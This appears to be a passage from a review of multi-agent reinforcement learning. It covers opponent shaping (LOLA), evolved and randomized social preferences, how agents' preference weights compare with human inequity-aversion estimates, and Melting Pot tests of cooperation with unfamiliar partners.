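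An agent that cannot see what others value has to infer it from their behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by searching for rewards that would explain an agent's choices. This is difficult when agents may care about each other. If A holds a door for B, A may want to help B or may simply like holding doors.

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) try to separate these motives. They assume each agent maximises its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others. A selfish agent has λ = 0, an agent that values the others' average reward as much as its own has λ = 1, and an agent with a negative λ wants to harm the others.

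They prove that watching one group is not enough, even if λ is known. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes an agent's rewards without changing its best behaviour, so an observer can't tell whether the rewards have been shaped. Their solution is to watch the same agents in different groups. If A also holds the door for someone who doesn't want to go through, concern for B can't be the reason. When each agent appears in two sufficiently different groups, an observer can recover that agent's own reward up to a constant. In the best case, adding one agent to the pool and observing three groups is enough.

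The proof assumes that the observed agents know each other's rewards and care equally about everyone they meet. It also assumes that all agents are equally consistent in choosing the actions they prefer. This matters for comparing rewards, because an agent with large rewards that often chooses badly can behave like one with small rewards that chooses carefully.

Inverse reinforcement learning can reveal that another agent likes pears, but it requires an assumption about how that agent makes decisions. Self-reference doesn't, because it evaluates what happens to the other agent rather than why it acted. Mohamed and colleagues propose combining the two in future work. An agent would start with its own values as a prior and correct that prior as it watches what others choose.

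## Must prosocial and reciprocal behaviour be built in, or can it be learned?

The agents described so far cooperate because their designers gave them a social preference, a rule for returning cooperation, or a belief about what others value. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* argues that amTFT's hand-written rules for reciprocity limit how widely it applies. Its alternative is that agents pursuing only their own reward can learn to cooperate if they learn in the right way.

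### Taking the partner's learning into account

A selfish learner improves its policy against its partner's current behaviour. A LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) agent instead tries to do well after its partner's next learning step. This is the basic idea of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent chooses its own updates to steer what its partner learns.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the two players' expected returns. A selfish learner changes θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁, which raises its own return fastest. A LOLA agent uses

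∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where η is the size of the partner's learning step. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's return would change if the partner's policy changed. The other factor, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter what the partner learns next. Their product is what the agent can gain by influencing the partner's learning.

For example, suppose cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3. The partner cooperates with probability q, and the agent returns each favour with probability r. Over a long game, the agent averages 3q − rq points per round and the partner 3rq − q. Each returned favour costs the agent a point, so its ordinary gradient for r is −q, and a selfish learner stops returning favours. But the partner's gradient for q is 3r − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate more if more than a third of its favours are returned.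 LOLA's added term is 3η(3 − r). If q and r are both 0.5 and η is 0.1, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 and the added term is 0.75. Their sum is 0.25, so the agent learns to return more favours.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, pairs of selfish learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a selfish learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the selfish learner −1.54, both better than the average for two selfish learners. In Coins, about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while selfish learners picked up coins regardless of colour. The LOLA agents' share fell to about 60 percent when they had to estimate their partner's policy from its actions.

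To compute the added term, the agent has to know or estimate its partner's policy, rewards and learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adds that the second derivatives are noisy and that LOLA considers only the immediate effect on the partner's learning. The formula also assumes the partner is a selfish learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt itself.

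### Treating the partner's learning as part of the game

Later methods don't need a formula for the partner's next update. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats a long series of episodes as a single game. The partner updates its policy between episodes, while the agent remembers the whole series and maximises its total reward over it. The agent can then discover by trial and error that an action makes its partner more cooperative several episodes later, without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule.

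Learners usually update on a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of B games, each action has about 1/B of the influence on the partner's update that it would have in a single game, but the update affects all B games. The method therefore credits each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with an earlier method's rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, the whole group ended up defecting.

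Against selfish learners, these learning-aware agents learn *extortion*, which means making cooperation the partner's best choice while keeping most of the gain. In the example above, an agent that returns 40 percent of favours earns 2.6 points per round from a partner that always cooperates, and the partner earns 0.2. When two extortionate agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and eventually both cooperate fully.

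Learning-aware agents need practice with both selfish learners and other learning-aware agents. They learned to cooperate with each other in mixed groups, but never escaped mutual defection in groups without selfish learners. Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain why LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its partner as a selfish learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. When the agent looks only a few steps ahead, this modelled learner still resembles the partner, and two LOLA agents cooperate. The resemblance disappears when they look many steps ahead, and both try to extort each other.

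Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, do without separate selfish and learning-aware agents. Their agents are neural networks that read the history so far of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They play half of their training episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. They aren't told which partner they have, so they learn to infer it and adapt within the episode. This makes them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other again leads to cooperation. The method uses standard reinforcement learning and no model of how the partner learns. The agents fell back into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies or told the agents who their partner was.

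*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to learn the agent's update rule. After each match, this network uses only the agent's experience and payoffs to change the agent's policy. After 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish learner was cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds and the agent in only 16.4 percent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start, the selfish learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds, so the cooperation came from the way the agent's policy changed over time. Two copies of the agent cooperated with each other in 93.4 percent of rounds. In Coins, however, the learned rule became almost the same as an ordinary policy gradient and did not shape the opponent.

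Shaping also works on small language models. Garcia Segura and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of them on repeated games. Two selfish learners converged on mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas a model trained to shape its partner led that partner into an outcome the shaper could exploit. In the Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping made both players better off.

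### Selfish learners that keep changing partners

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, found that selfish learners can reach cooperation without shaping. They simulated 1,000 of them playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the first section. In fixed pairs, the average payoff ended up close to the 1 point for mutual defection. When they paired the learners at random before every learning step, the average first fell but eventually reached 3, and the whole population cooperated.

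The conditions were favourable, since each encounter lasted 10,000 rounds on average and, in the main simulations, the learners knew exactly how a small change in strategy would affect their payoff. Cooperation did not always emerge when learners swapped partners within small groups. Still, this is the clearest evidence that cooperation requires neither a social preference nor a model of how others learn, because these learners had neither.

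### Evolving the preferences themselves

Another approach keeps social preferences but selects them by evolution. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave each agent a small *reward network*, which turns the smoothed rewards of all five players in a game into an extra reward for the agent. The agents learned to play Cleanup and Harvest with this extra reward, while a slower evolutionary process copied and slightly altered the networks that did best.

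The outcome depended on how the best networks were chosen. When each agent had its own reward network, scored by that agent's return, and was grouped with others at random, evolution did not improve results in Cleanup and improved them only moderately in Harvest. A generous agent gives up some of its own return to help everyone in its group, so this kind of selection favours selfishness.

Two changes solved the problem. The first gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total return. The second let agents keep their own networks but matched cooperative agents mostly with each other. Both did about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

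The evolved preferences differed between games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, evolution produced a more complex function with two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think may help prevent others from taking too many apples. Hughes and colleagues had also needed different preferences for the two games. Evolution found them without a search by hand, but it still needed everyone's true rewards.

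McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, asked whether selfish learning would survive competition with a more social rule. Under their alternative, *fairness-mediated team learning*, a player tries small random changes to its strategy. With probability ω, the player keeps a change only if it raises the two players' total payoff, and otherwise only if it narrows the gap between their payoffs. ω falls as the gap grows, so fairness matters more when the payoffs are more unequal.

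In a game where each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 percent of runs. When just one player used a social rule that valued both total payoff and fairness, most pairs cooperated, even when both players began by always defecting. Mutual defection is equal but inefficient, so the social learner occasionally tries cooperating. Once its strategy rewards cooperation, the selfish partner gains by cooperating too. Both parts of the rule are necessary. A learner that valued only the total ended up cooperating with a defector, and one that valued only fairness settled for equal but low payoffs.

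McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rule with the higher average payoff spread through a population. If players had fewer than about 20 learning steps with a partner, selfish learning won. With about 60 steps, the social rule took over even if only one player in 1,000 had it at the start. Selfish learning could survive in some games where taking turns is best, because selfish pairs reach a high total payoff in those games, even if they divide it unfairly.

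These simulations help explain how a social preference could become part of an agent before it starts to learn. They don't show that evolution would produce this particular rule, since the researchers wrote both rules and selection acted only on those two.

### Training with random social preferences

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) gives agents social preferences during training and removes them afterwards. At the start of each episode, the method divides the agents into random groups and makes the members of each group share their rewards in random proportions. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these proportions, so it can't be sure whether another agent is a friend or a rival and has to respond to how that agent behaves.

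Baker tested the agents in the original game, where each earned only its own reward. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with each other and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained selfishly always defected. Uncertainty about how rewards were shared was important, because agents that knew they always shared rewards equally never learned to reciprocate.

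When three players took turns, the agents also learned indirect reciprocity. An agent was more likely to defect on a player it had only watched if that player had defected on others. Tracking reputations over longer periods was harder, and agents learned it only if they sometimes trained against earlier versions of each other.

In *Oasis*, three simulated bodies compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. Agents trained with random preferences earned more and died less often than selfish learners, but a single agent suffered up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode. The other two had formed a team and mostly shut it out.

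### What the designer still chooses

The table compares four of these methods with amTFT.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Players per game | With a partner that never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Two policies and a rule for switching | 2 | Stops cooperating with a defector |
| LOLA | A model of the partner's learning | 2 | Keeps trying to influence it |
| Weis and colleagues | Random strategies to practise against | 2 | Finds the best response |
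| Wang and colleagues | Selection by group return, or matching of cooperators | 5 | Keeps its evolved preference |
| Baker | Random reward sharing in training | 2 to 5 | Defects more on defectors |

None of these designers leaves everything to learning. Selecting reward networks by the group's return is a slower form of training agents on a shared reward. In 40 percent of cases, Lee and colleagues trained their update rule against itself and credited both copies with the average of their two payoffs. This is a prosociality weight of 0.5 that applies only during training. Morri and colleagues' agent learns its cooperative and hostile policies from its own reward, but the rule for switching between them is built in and follows amTFT. Like amTFT, the agent can teach selfish learners to cooperate even after its own learning has stopped.

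Agents with less built in usually need more training. In Oasis, 1,000 iterations of Baker's training took about 3.8 million episodes, and the agents formed teams less reliably than agents trained with fixed teams. A prosociality weight adds one number to the reward, but the agent still has to learn how to cooperate.

Most work on shaping involves two players. *Advantage Alignment*, a shaping method from 2025, also works with more. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, in which an agent adds the following to the score of each action:

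βγ × (how much better than expected the agent has recently done) × (how much the action benefits the others).

The agent therefore favours actions that help others when it has been doing well, and actions that harm them when it has been doing badly. Although the formula comes from self-interested shaping, it resembles a reciprocal social preference. It also has the same weakness in groups as CCC, because the first factor is the same for every other player, regardless of who caused the agent's good or bad results. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that agents that learned to use reputation cooperated more than LOLA agents in a ten-agent game where doing a favour lowers the giver's own payoff.

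The approaches differ more when the partner doesn't learn. If the partner in the LOLA example cooperates half the time whatever happens, the agent still learns to cooperate each time the partner has cooperated, so it loses 0.5 points per round without changing the partner's behaviour. Weis and colleagues' agents avoid this mistake by adapting to their partner, but the best response to a partner that always cooperates is to defect. A self-interested agent that has learned to cooperate does so only with partners that can punish defection. An agent with a prosociality weight of 0.5 would keep cooperating with a partner that can't punish it, but also with one that exploits it.

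People may not respond to shaping as selfish learners do. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which people unknowingly played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer. They would have earned the most by always cooperating, whether the program was generous or extortionate. They cooperated in 85.4 percent of the last three rounds against the generous program, but in only 33.3 percent against the extortionate one, about as often as at the start. The difference disappeared when people knew their opponent was a computer.

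## Are the preferences given to agents the ones people have?

Anyone who builds a social preference into an agent has to choose how much weight to give it. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of inequity-aversion weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 (dislike of having less than others) and β = 0.05 (dislike of having more). Economists have spent more than twenty years estimating the same two weights for people.

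### Human weights and agents' weights

Fehr and Schmidt made the first attempt in 1999, choosing a distribution of weights to match behaviour in earlier ultimatum games. They set α at 0, 0.5 and 1 for 30 percent of people each, and at 4 for the other 10 percent. They set β at 0 and 0.25 for 30 percent each, and at 0.6 for the other 40 percent. The averages are 0.85 for α and 0.315 for β.

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average α is 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the average β is 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). Correcting for selective publication changes the averages to 0.34 for α and 0.40 for β, which makes β the larger of the two.

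The individual estimates vary a great deal. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, so the typical participant in those samples didn't mind being behind. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, but β, the weight on being ahead, was larger than α in most of the studies that measured both.

Hughes and colleagues' α of 5 is nearly 11 times the human average and higher than any of the 145 estimates, the largest of which is 4.5. Their β is about one seventh of the human average. In an ultimatum game over $20, a person with α = 5 would reject an offer of $9.

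Averages can hide distinct groups of people. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had students in Zurich make 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and used a statistical method that sorts people into types without defining the types in advance. Among the 160 students whose choices were consistent enough to analyse, they found three types, none of them purely selfish. Roughly 40 percent were strong altruists, 50 percent moderate altruists, and 10 percent "behindness averse", meaning they would pay to reduce the payoff of someone who had more.

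The table converts each of these weights into the most that someone would pay to change another person's payoff by $1, assuming only two people and a single payment.

| | If the other person has more | If the other person has less |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt's average weights | 46 cents to take $1 away | 46 cents to add $1 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi's average weights | 32 cents to take $1 away | 49 cents to add $1 |
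| Strong altruists | 19 cents to add $1 | 86 cents to add $1 |
| Moderate altruists | 7 cents to add $1 | 15 cents to add $1 |
| Behindness-averse students | 30 cents to take $1 away | about nothing |
| Hughes and colleagues' agents | 83 cents to take $1 away | 5 cents to add $1 |
| Prosocial agents (s = 0.5) | $1 to add $1 | $1 to add $1 |

(Bruhin and colleagues give 78 cents for the behindness-averse students, but their estimated weight of −0.437 implies about 30 cents in their own utility function.)

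The closest match is between prosocial agents and strong altruists who are ahead. But strong altruists pay less than a quarter as much to help others when they are behind, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 values others' rewards the same in both cases. Hughes and colleagues' agents most resemble the behindness-averse minority, though they dislike being behind much more.

### Angles that mean different things

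The gap seems even larger for social value orientation (SVO). In the usual version, a person with an angle of θ would pay up to tan θ dollars to give someone else $1. The strong altruists' 86 cents corresponds to an angle of 41°, and the moderate altruists' 15 cents to 9°. In Cleanup, McKee and colleagues got high returns only from populations with an average of 75°, which in the usual version would mean paying $3.73 to give someone $1. At an average of 60°, the mean return was 318.5, but returns varied widely between populations (standard deviation 335).

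However, McKee and colleagues' angle is only a target, and how much reward an agent gives up to reach it depends on a separate weight, w. In the two populations they examined closely, the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. An agent set to 75° is therefore probably less generous than a person who measures 75° on the usual scale.

McKee and colleagues also chose the weight w without using human data. They tried several values on populations of 20 agents with a target of 90° and kept the one that gave the highest collective return, which was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. They then used these values for every other population, including the selfish ones.

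### Laboratory payoffs and rewards in a grid

Multiplying every reward in a game by ten doesn't change the relative effect of Fehr and Schmidt's weights, because the gaps between players grow in the same proportion. But it weakens the effect of McKee and colleagues' w, because the points grow while the angle stays the same. An agent with w = 0.1 would then give far less weight to the division of rewards.

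The effect of Hughes and colleagues' weights depends instead on how rewards are smoothed over time. In the earlier example with apples, smoothing gave a β of 0.05 the effect of 0.5, but it multiplies α by the same factor. If smoothed rewards kept 85 percent of their value from one step to the next, β would have an effect of about 0.33, as in people, while α would have an effect of about 33, roughly 70 times the human average. No amount of smoothing would bring both effects to human levels at once, though Hughes and colleagues mostly studied the two dislikes in separate agents.

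Learning may require a large α. In the earlier example with two agents, B was 2.44 points behind when it fined A. With the human average α of 0.467, B's penalty in that step would have been 1.14 points, barely more than the 1 point B gives up to fine A. In a group of five, the formula divides the penalty for one agent's lead by four, so B would lose more from the fine than it could gain within that step. The fine might still bring a net gain over the following steps, but B would have to learn this from a weak signal.

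People also care about how others came by their money. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023) reviews evidence that merit, luck and equality of opportunity affect how people want money to be divided. In most of the experiments behind the human estimates, the experimenter provides the money, whereas agents in Cleanup collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans the river. Someone who resents a free rider eating those apples might not resent an equally rich agent that had helped clean the river, but an inequity-averse agent incurs the same penalty in both cases.

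### Does a person have the same preferences in every game?

Even a weight measured perfectly in one game would be of limited use if it didn't apply to others. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) tested whether weights carry over by having the same 72 people play four games for up to £20. They inferred each person's α from the ultimatum game. For example, someone who rejects £5 but accepts £6 has an α between 0.5 and 0.75.

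The experiment measured β with a series of choices between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and having both players receive the same smaller amount. A person who would give up the £20 for £12 each, but not for £11 each, has a β between 0.4 and 0.45. Eleven people's answers didn't give a single value for one of the weights.

The other two games tested the weights. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moved first, mutual cooperation paid each player £14, while defecting on a cooperator paid the defector £17 and the cooperator £7. The model therefore predicts that a second mover will return cooperation if 14 is more than 17 − 10β, so if β is above 0.3. In a two-player public goods game, each £1 contributed paid both players £0.70, so withholding £1 gained a player £0.30 and put them £1 further ahead of their partner. The threshold is again 0.3, so the model predicts that the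 same people will cooperate in both games if they expect their partner to cooperate.

The model predicted the choices of the group as a whole quite well, but a person's measured weights were a poor guide to what that person did in the other games. Individual changes can cancel out across a group. For example, if half of a group cooperates in one game and the other half in the next, the cooperation rate stays the same although everyone has changed their choice. Blanco and colleagues conclude that the model seems to capture different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person.

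Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand were more optimistic in 2014, arguing that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general disposition to cooperate. The two positions are partly compatible, because a person may be more cooperative than others in many games even if no single pair of α and β values fits their choices in all of those games.

There is also good evidence that preferences are stable over time. Bruhin and colleagues invited their students back after three months, and 76 percent fell into the same type as before. The behindness-averse type was the least stable, as only 56.5 percent of the students in it at the second session had been in it at the first.

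At the second session the students also played ten trust games, in which a partner could give up a safe payoff and rely on the student to share a larger one. Personality and demographic data explained 5.9 percent of the variation in whether students shared. Adding predictions based on their type raised this to 34.9 percent, and adding each student's individual weights raised it only to 37.4 percent. Part of the first increase probably doesn't reflect differences between people, because the predictions also depend on how much sharing costs the student in each game. The behindness-averse students shared about as often as the moderate altruists, although their estimated weights implied that they would never share.

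### Context and culture

The type of task affects the estimates too. In Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis, α averages 0.24 when people choose between divisions of money and 0.83 when their payoff also depends on what another player does. For β, the averages are 0.37 and 0.23. An α estimated from rejected offers also reflects the wish to punish an unfair proposer. An agent with such an α would treat anyone who is ahead as if they had been unfair, including an agent that was merely lucky.

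The average β was also higher in studies from southern Europe (0.48) than in those from northern Europe or the United States (both 0.28), though Nunnari and Pozzi warn that some of their groups are small. The samples come from about 11 mostly rich countries, so they are far from covering the full range of human societies. People in some of the small-scale societies mentioned earlier accepted offers that students usually reject.

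Even the types that appear can depend on who is sampled. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, studied 1,731 people who broadly represented the French- and German-speaking population of Switzerland. They also found three types, but a different set, with 45 to 54 percent of people inequality averse, 30 to 42 percent altruistic, and 10 to 24 percent mainly selfish. The inequality-averse group, the largest here, did not appear among the Zurich students.

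Bruhin and colleagues suggest that young, educated people may be less averse to inequality. But Nunnari and Pozzi found no clear difference between the average weights of students and those of other people, so the tasks may also have affected the results. Fehr and colleagues offered an equal split in every choice they used to identify the types, while Bruhin and colleagues never offered one.

### Prediction or fit?

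The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked disputed with Fehr and Schmidt whether the inequity-aversion model predicts behaviour or is only fitted to it afterwards. Fehr and Schmidt chose their distribution of weights to match ultimatum games, so the model's success in those games does not test it. If researchers could also choose new weights for every other game, they could make the model fit a wide range of results, and a good fit would be weak evidence for the theory. Applying the model to a new game tests it only if the weights stay fixed.

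In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, which is a test of this kind, the model predicted the behaviour of groups but mostly failed to predict that of individuals. Fehr and colleagues' data are more favourable to models of this family. They estimated weights from 12 sets of choices and used them to predict decisions in others, where one player was always ahead. With one pair of weights for each of the three types, they predicted 66.5 to 72.5 percent of choices exactly, and separate weights for every person did no better overall. Each choice had seven options, so random guessing would have been right 14 percent of the time. A machine-learning method that fitted the original choices almost perfectly predicted only 28 to 33 percent of the new ones. But all of these choices were divisions of money with a passive stranger, so the new choices differed from the original ones much less than a Prisoner's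 Dilemma differs from an ultimatum game.

The same objection applies more strongly to artificial agents. Hughes and colleagues, like McKee and colleagues, chose weights based on how well they performed in the games being studied. Their results show that a preference can produce cooperation in a game, but not that a designer could have chosen the right weights beforehand. Researchers could test that by choosing the weights in Cleanup and using them unchanged in Harvest. The results so far are not encouraging, since a dislike of being ahead worked well in Cleanup but brought only a small improvement in Harvest.

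### What kind of prior the evidence supports

Little evidence supports building fixed preference weights into agents as a model of people. Estimates of α differ by a factor of more than three between kinds of task, and an average may not describe any real person. The average student in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment would pay about 10 cents to give $1 to someone who already had more. In some choices, however, up to 20 percent of the students paid to reduce the other person's payoff. If every agent had the average weights, none would be willing to do this.

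A family of utility functions is easier to defend if it is broad enough. Most of the Zurich sample were altruists who would help someone richer than themselves, and Fehr and Schmidt's original limits on α and β exclude them. The more general form, with separate weights for being ahead and behind and a term for reciprocity, covers all the types found in both Swiss studies.

Within that family, a distribution over a few types seems the best starting point, since three types predicted choices about as well as a separate estimate for each person. The share of each type matters a great deal, though. In Harvest, one agent that disliked being behind was enough to police a group of five. With the Zurich students' shares, a random group of five would include at least one behindness-averse person 41 percent of the time. In the general population, where at least 45 percent of people were inequality-averse,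 such a group would include someone who dislikes being behind about 95 percent of the time.

An agent can correct such a prior as it watches its partner, but Blanco and colleagues' results suggest that it shouldn't apply everything it learns in one game to another. A partner's rejection of a low offer in an ultimatum game is some evidence of how they respond to low offers, but much weaker evidence of whether they will return cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

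## Do the agents cooperate with partners they have never met, including people?

In most experiments so far, agents played with partners they had trained with or with bots the researchers had made for them. Agents that learn together can adapt to each other's habits, so a high score in self-play is weak evidence of how well they will do with anyone else.

### Testing agents with strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a standard test, with about 85 scenarios, of how agents do with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. The games include versions of Cleanup, Commons Harvest, Coins, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

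Researchers can train their agents, the *focal population*, in a game for as long as they like and by any method. They then test some of these agents in the same game with a *background population* of bots the agents have never met. In *resident mode*, the focal agents are in the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In *visitor mode*, they are in the minority and have to fit in. For example, in one planting game, four visitors who prefer red berries join twelve players who all plant green ones. Berries ripen faster if most of them are the same colour, so the visitors have to accept green.

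The score is the average return of the focal agents, rescaled so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. The best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test scenario.

Agapiou and colleagues used several standard learning methods to train selfish agents on their own rewards and prosocial agents on the average reward of all players. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower. Agapiou and colleagues point to the lazy agent problem and to the difficulty of learning which action earned a shared reward. But only prosocial agents did significantly better than random in Cleanup, and they also had the best scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. A method that does well in all the games would therefore have to produce agents that are prosocial in some and selfish in others.

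The scores can be misleading. In Coins, an agent that moved at random lost so many points that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none of them had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots already in the kitchen, while the trained agents interfered with them.

A high score also doesn't prove that an agent cooperates, because the score excludes the background players' returns. For example, a visitor that meets an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma scores highest by defecting.

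### What the contest rewarded

This weakness affected a 2023 public contest described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024). The contest used four games, including Cleanup with seven players and a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight. In the final, 23 teams faced 51 new scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier agents.

The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game instead of using learning, and included a way to distinguish its own agents from strangers. Many high-scoring teams, especially those that relied on hand-written rules, left the background players with low returns. In a game about territory, two focal agents eliminated the only stranger and then divided the land between themselves. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only by the focal agents' returns.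 They now recommend several measures of welfare.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results to find out which skills the entries had. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it requires, and the reanalysis kept seven of these labels, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. For each entry, a statistical model estimated a success rate θ for each skill and a base rate ρ that replaces θ when a scenario does not require the skill. The entry's expected score on a scenario is the product of the rates for the seven skills.

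For example, an entry with a ρ of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.70 (0.95^7) in a scenario that requires none of the skills. If its θ for reciprocity is 0.6, its expected score falls to 0.44 in a scenario that requires reciprocity.

The best entries stood out for their high ρ. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions than some of the leaders, so the leaders may have won mainly in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage. However, the model infers skills from the agents' scores, not their behaviour, so an entry could get a low estimate for reciprocity because it did badly for another reason in scenarios that required it. Some skills also appeared in only a few scenarios.

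*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest that applied the same kind of test to language-model agents.

### Practice with partners who have different preferences

One way to prepare an agent for strangers is to train it with a wide range of partners. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) used social value orientation (SVO) to create this range. For the two-player games, they trained four bots with SVO angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, using the ordinary weighted sum of rewards. At −15°, a bot gives up some reward to reduce its partner's. They then froze the bots and trained a new selfish learner against them.

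They tested this learner in four Melting Pot games. In the three two-player games, players collect green and red tokens before they interact, and the share of green tokens determines how likely they are to cooperate. The strangers included cooperators, defectors, tit-for-tat players, and players who cooperate until their partner defects. In Externality Mushrooms, five players eat mushrooms that reward the eater, the others, or everybody. The table shows the average scores.

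| | Learner trained with varied SVOs | Learner trained with selfish bots | Selfish bots themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Practice with varied partners produced the best score only in the Stag Hunt, and only by 0.02, but it did change how the learner played. Selfish bots never hunt, so a learner that trains with them never hunts either. The varied bots included both hunters and foragers, and the learner came to hunt with hunters and forage with foragers. In Chicken, it learned to give way to defectors and exploit cooperators, but this did not help it with the strangers in the test.

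In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish learner came to defect against everyone. Each bot had learned either to always cooperate or to always defect, and defection is the best response to both. The learner therefore also defected against tit-for-tat players, although cooperating with them would have earned it more. Varied preferences don't help a selfish learner in this game unless some of its practice partners return cooperation. Baker's agents, whose preferences were uncertain and changed from episode to episode, did learn to reciprocate.

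In Externality Mushrooms, varying the partners' skill helped more. When the learner also practised with copies of the bots from earlier in their training, its score rose to 0.764 with the varied bots and 0.846 with the selfish ones.

### Which side of the road?

Two agents that both aim to cooperate can still fail if they have learned different conventions. The theory behind amTFT assumes that this problem does not arise. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, study how an agent can learn the convention of a group it is about to join.

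In their traffic game, ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals, earning 1 point for each goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Each group did well by itself, but an agent placed in a group with the opposite convention scored poorly. Better training would not solve this, because both conventions are equilibria and nothing in the game favours either.

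Their remedy is to show the agent a few examples of what the existing group does. Each example is a pair of a state s and the action a that a group member took in it. The agent trains in self-play as usual, but on the combined objective

(usual policy-gradient objective) + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the examples and λ sets their weight. The second part increases when the agent's policy π makes the observed actions more likely. In the traffic game, 20 examples (two for each agent) were enough for a new agent to learn the right side of the road. An agent that only imitated the 20 examples drove badly. It needs self-play to learn how to drive and the examples only to learn on which side.

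A theorem for a simpler learning rule helps explain why so few examples can be enough. It applies when moving one player's behaviour closer to a convention also moves the other's best response closer to it. In that case, if some of the observed actions are added to the initial policy, learning reaches the right convention from every starting point that would have led there anyway, and from some that would not.

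The examples should influence where learning starts without permanently restricting it. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and get a point for every other agent that chooses the same. The only equilibria are all A and all B. If one agent must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and this split was not an equilibrium before. Shrinking the weight λ during training can prevent this, although a fixed weight worked in the experiments.

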